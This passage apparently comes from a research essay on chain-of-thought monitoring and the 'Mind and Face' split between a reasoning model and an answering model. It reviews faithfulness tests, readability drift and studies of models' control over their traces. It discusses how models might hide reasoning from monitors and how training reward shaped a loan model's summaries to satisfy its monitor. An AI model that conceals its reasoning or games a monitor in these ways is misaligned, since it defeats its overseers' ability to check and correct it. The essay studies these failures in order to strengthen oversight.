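The two measures differ considerably, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both measures rise sharply for three of these models. The larger Qwen models were mostly unaffected. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than Qwen2.5-7B. Another 200 training steps with varied positions almost eliminated the problem in Qwen2.5-3B, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still had a rate of 17.8% by the number check.

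The order of training may have made the problem worse. The models were trained first to give only a letter, then to give the letter followed by reasoning, and only in the last stage to reason before giving the letter. They could have learned to choose A in the earlier stages, when no reasoning came before the answer.

In the notation used earlier, training changed p(a | q, r) a great deal and left p(r | q) largely sound. Mind and Face is meant to produce roughly this result, with the pressure falling on the answer alone, but here it happened with one set of weights. With either one model or two, someone who checked only the trace could approve it while the user still got the wrong answer. Overseers therefore need to compare the trace with the answer. They could give the trace to an unrelated model and check whether it reaches the same answer as the Face. If it doesn't, the Face may have departed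 from the reasoning, although the unrelated model could also have made a mistake.

### What the answerer might do wrong

A Face as capable as the Mind might work out its own answer and ignore the trace, which would then explain little about the answer. A developer could make this less likely by using a smaller model as the Face and not letting it write a trace of its own. The Face could then do only a limited amount of reasoning between one token and the next, which Sheffield and colleagues try to measure. But even a small model can answer easy questions unaided, and the developer would want to know when it was doing so.

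Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, offer three tests that a developer could adapt. They were designed for a single model, but they need only the probability of an answer, so they would also work on a Face reading a Mind's trace. The first test removes the trace and sees how much less probable the answer becomes. With p for the answer's probability with the trace and p₀ for its probability without,

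Necessity = (log p − log p₀) ÷ −(log p + log p₀)

If the trace raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the score is 2.20 ÷ 2.41 = 0.91. A score near 0 means the model didn't need the trace. The second test paraphrases the trace to see whether the answer depends on the trace's wording. The third replaces the trace with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task, to see whether the content matters or only the extra computation.

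The researchers deliberately trained versions of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model to reason badly in three ways, and the tests distinguished between the faults. However, the formula can be misleading when a model is nearly certain of its answer without the trace. If the trace raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.999, the score is still 0.82, although the model would almost always have given that answer without it. The researchers chose tasks that a similar model solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning, so this problem would seldom have arisen. It would matter with a capable Face, the case in which a developer most needs the test.

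The opposite objection is that a weak Face may spoil a good answer. In the hand-over experiments on medical calculations, Nemotron-1.5B did much worse with GPT-OSS-20B's traces than GPT-OSS-20B did itself, but leaving the stated answers in the traces closed most of the gap. In Mind and Face, answer leakage is part of the design, because the Face receives the conclusion and only has to present it. If the conclusion is a number or a choice, ordinary software can check that the Face repeated it correctly. Long advice is harder to check, because a weak Face could drop a condition that changes its meaning.

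Using two models also takes more memory and computing than using one. The developer has to keep both sets of weights in memory, and the Face has to process the whole trace before it can write anything. At worst, the computing doubles, because a developer could run both models at every token and use only the output of the one whose turn it was. In one early trial, with models of the same size in both roles and no attempt to save time, training runs took 30% longer. A smaller Face would need less memory and computing. Kokotajlo points out that companies that hide their traces already seem to run a second model to write the summaries that users see.

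### Will the traces stay readable?

Rewarding a Mind only for correct answers does not train it to write reasoning that people can read. An early objection to Lanham's proposal was that such a reward encourages a model to pack more meaning into each word than people do, until its language drifts away from theirs. DeepSeek saw something similar when R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. Kokotajlo expects the drift to continue as reinforcement learning grows, and expects researchers to find that models do better when they do some of their reasoning without words. Companies would then have to give up readable traces, keep them and fall behind competitors, or all agree to keep them, which he doubts they will do.

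A developer could reward the Mind for being readable, but that would put some training pressure back on the trace. How much harm this does probably depends on what the reward measures. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language measured only form, so a frank thought and a guarded one in the same language would have scored alike. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model when another model could finish its reasoning, and that reward also doesn't depend directly on how the reasoning sounds. A grader asked whether a trace is "clear and sensible" would be riskier, because it might mark down a clear statement of a bad intention.

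Some people doubt that a trace was ever a good guide to what a model is doing. Kokotajlo replies by comparing the model to a child who does sums by counting on their fingers. With a little more training the child could do the sums mentally, but until then, anyone watching the fingers can mostly follow the working. The comparison works better for hard problems, which a model can't solve without writing out steps, than for simple bad decisions, which may need no steps.

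Even a readable and faithful trace can fail to reveal some dangers. One critic of Lanham's proposal argued that people who drive a species to extinction nearly always do so unintentionally, by changing its surroundings for other reasons. An AI system could do great harm in the same way, and its trace would contain no harmful intention. Lanham answered that her proposal was aimed at bad reasoning and that other dangers would need other methods. She also suggested having several different models look for harmful side effects. Those models would have to predict the effects themselves, and separating the reasoner from the answerer doesn't make that easier.

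### Can models control what they write?

A model might also hide its reasoning on purpose if it could control what it writes in its trace, but so far models are bad at controlling it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports tests from 2026 on 13 reasoning models. The tests combined more than 13,000 ordinary problems with instructions about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often a model wrote in its trace that it was failing to comply and then kept failing. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised these rates only slightly.

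Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. One OLMo model's score fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI concludes that deliberate concealment is unlikely to be a major risk to oversight at present, but says it doesn't know why control is so poor or whether this will last.

Separating the reasoner from the answerer may not make a capable system easier to oversee. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) trained four open-weight models on 240 examples of reasoning traces that followed instructions. Their average score on OpenAI's tests rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, although most of the tests' instructions differed from those in the training examples. He also notes that successive OpenAI models scored 2.6% (GPT-5), 6.0% (GPT-5.1) and 15.4% (GPT-5.2). These scores are still low, and he has not shown that the extra control makes a model harder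 to monitor. But if so little training can triple the average, ordinary training might accidentally have a similar effect.

Poor control also makes it harder for developers to shape what the Mind writes. If a model can't keep to lowercase letters when asked, developers can't rely on instructions to make the Mind write in a form that suits people or the Face. They have to use training or a paraphraser instead.

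The main implication for Mind and Face is that current models are more likely to hide things because training rewarded it than because they choose to. The loan model had no private trace to plan in, but the reward still shaped its summaries until they contained what the monitor checked for. A low controllability score wouldn't have ruled this out. The test measures whether a model can follow an instruction, and nobody instructed the loan model to hide anything. OpenAI accepts that training pressure could make traces harder to monitor even if controllability stays low. Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it planned to publish controllability scores alongside its measurements of how easily a monitor can read the traces.
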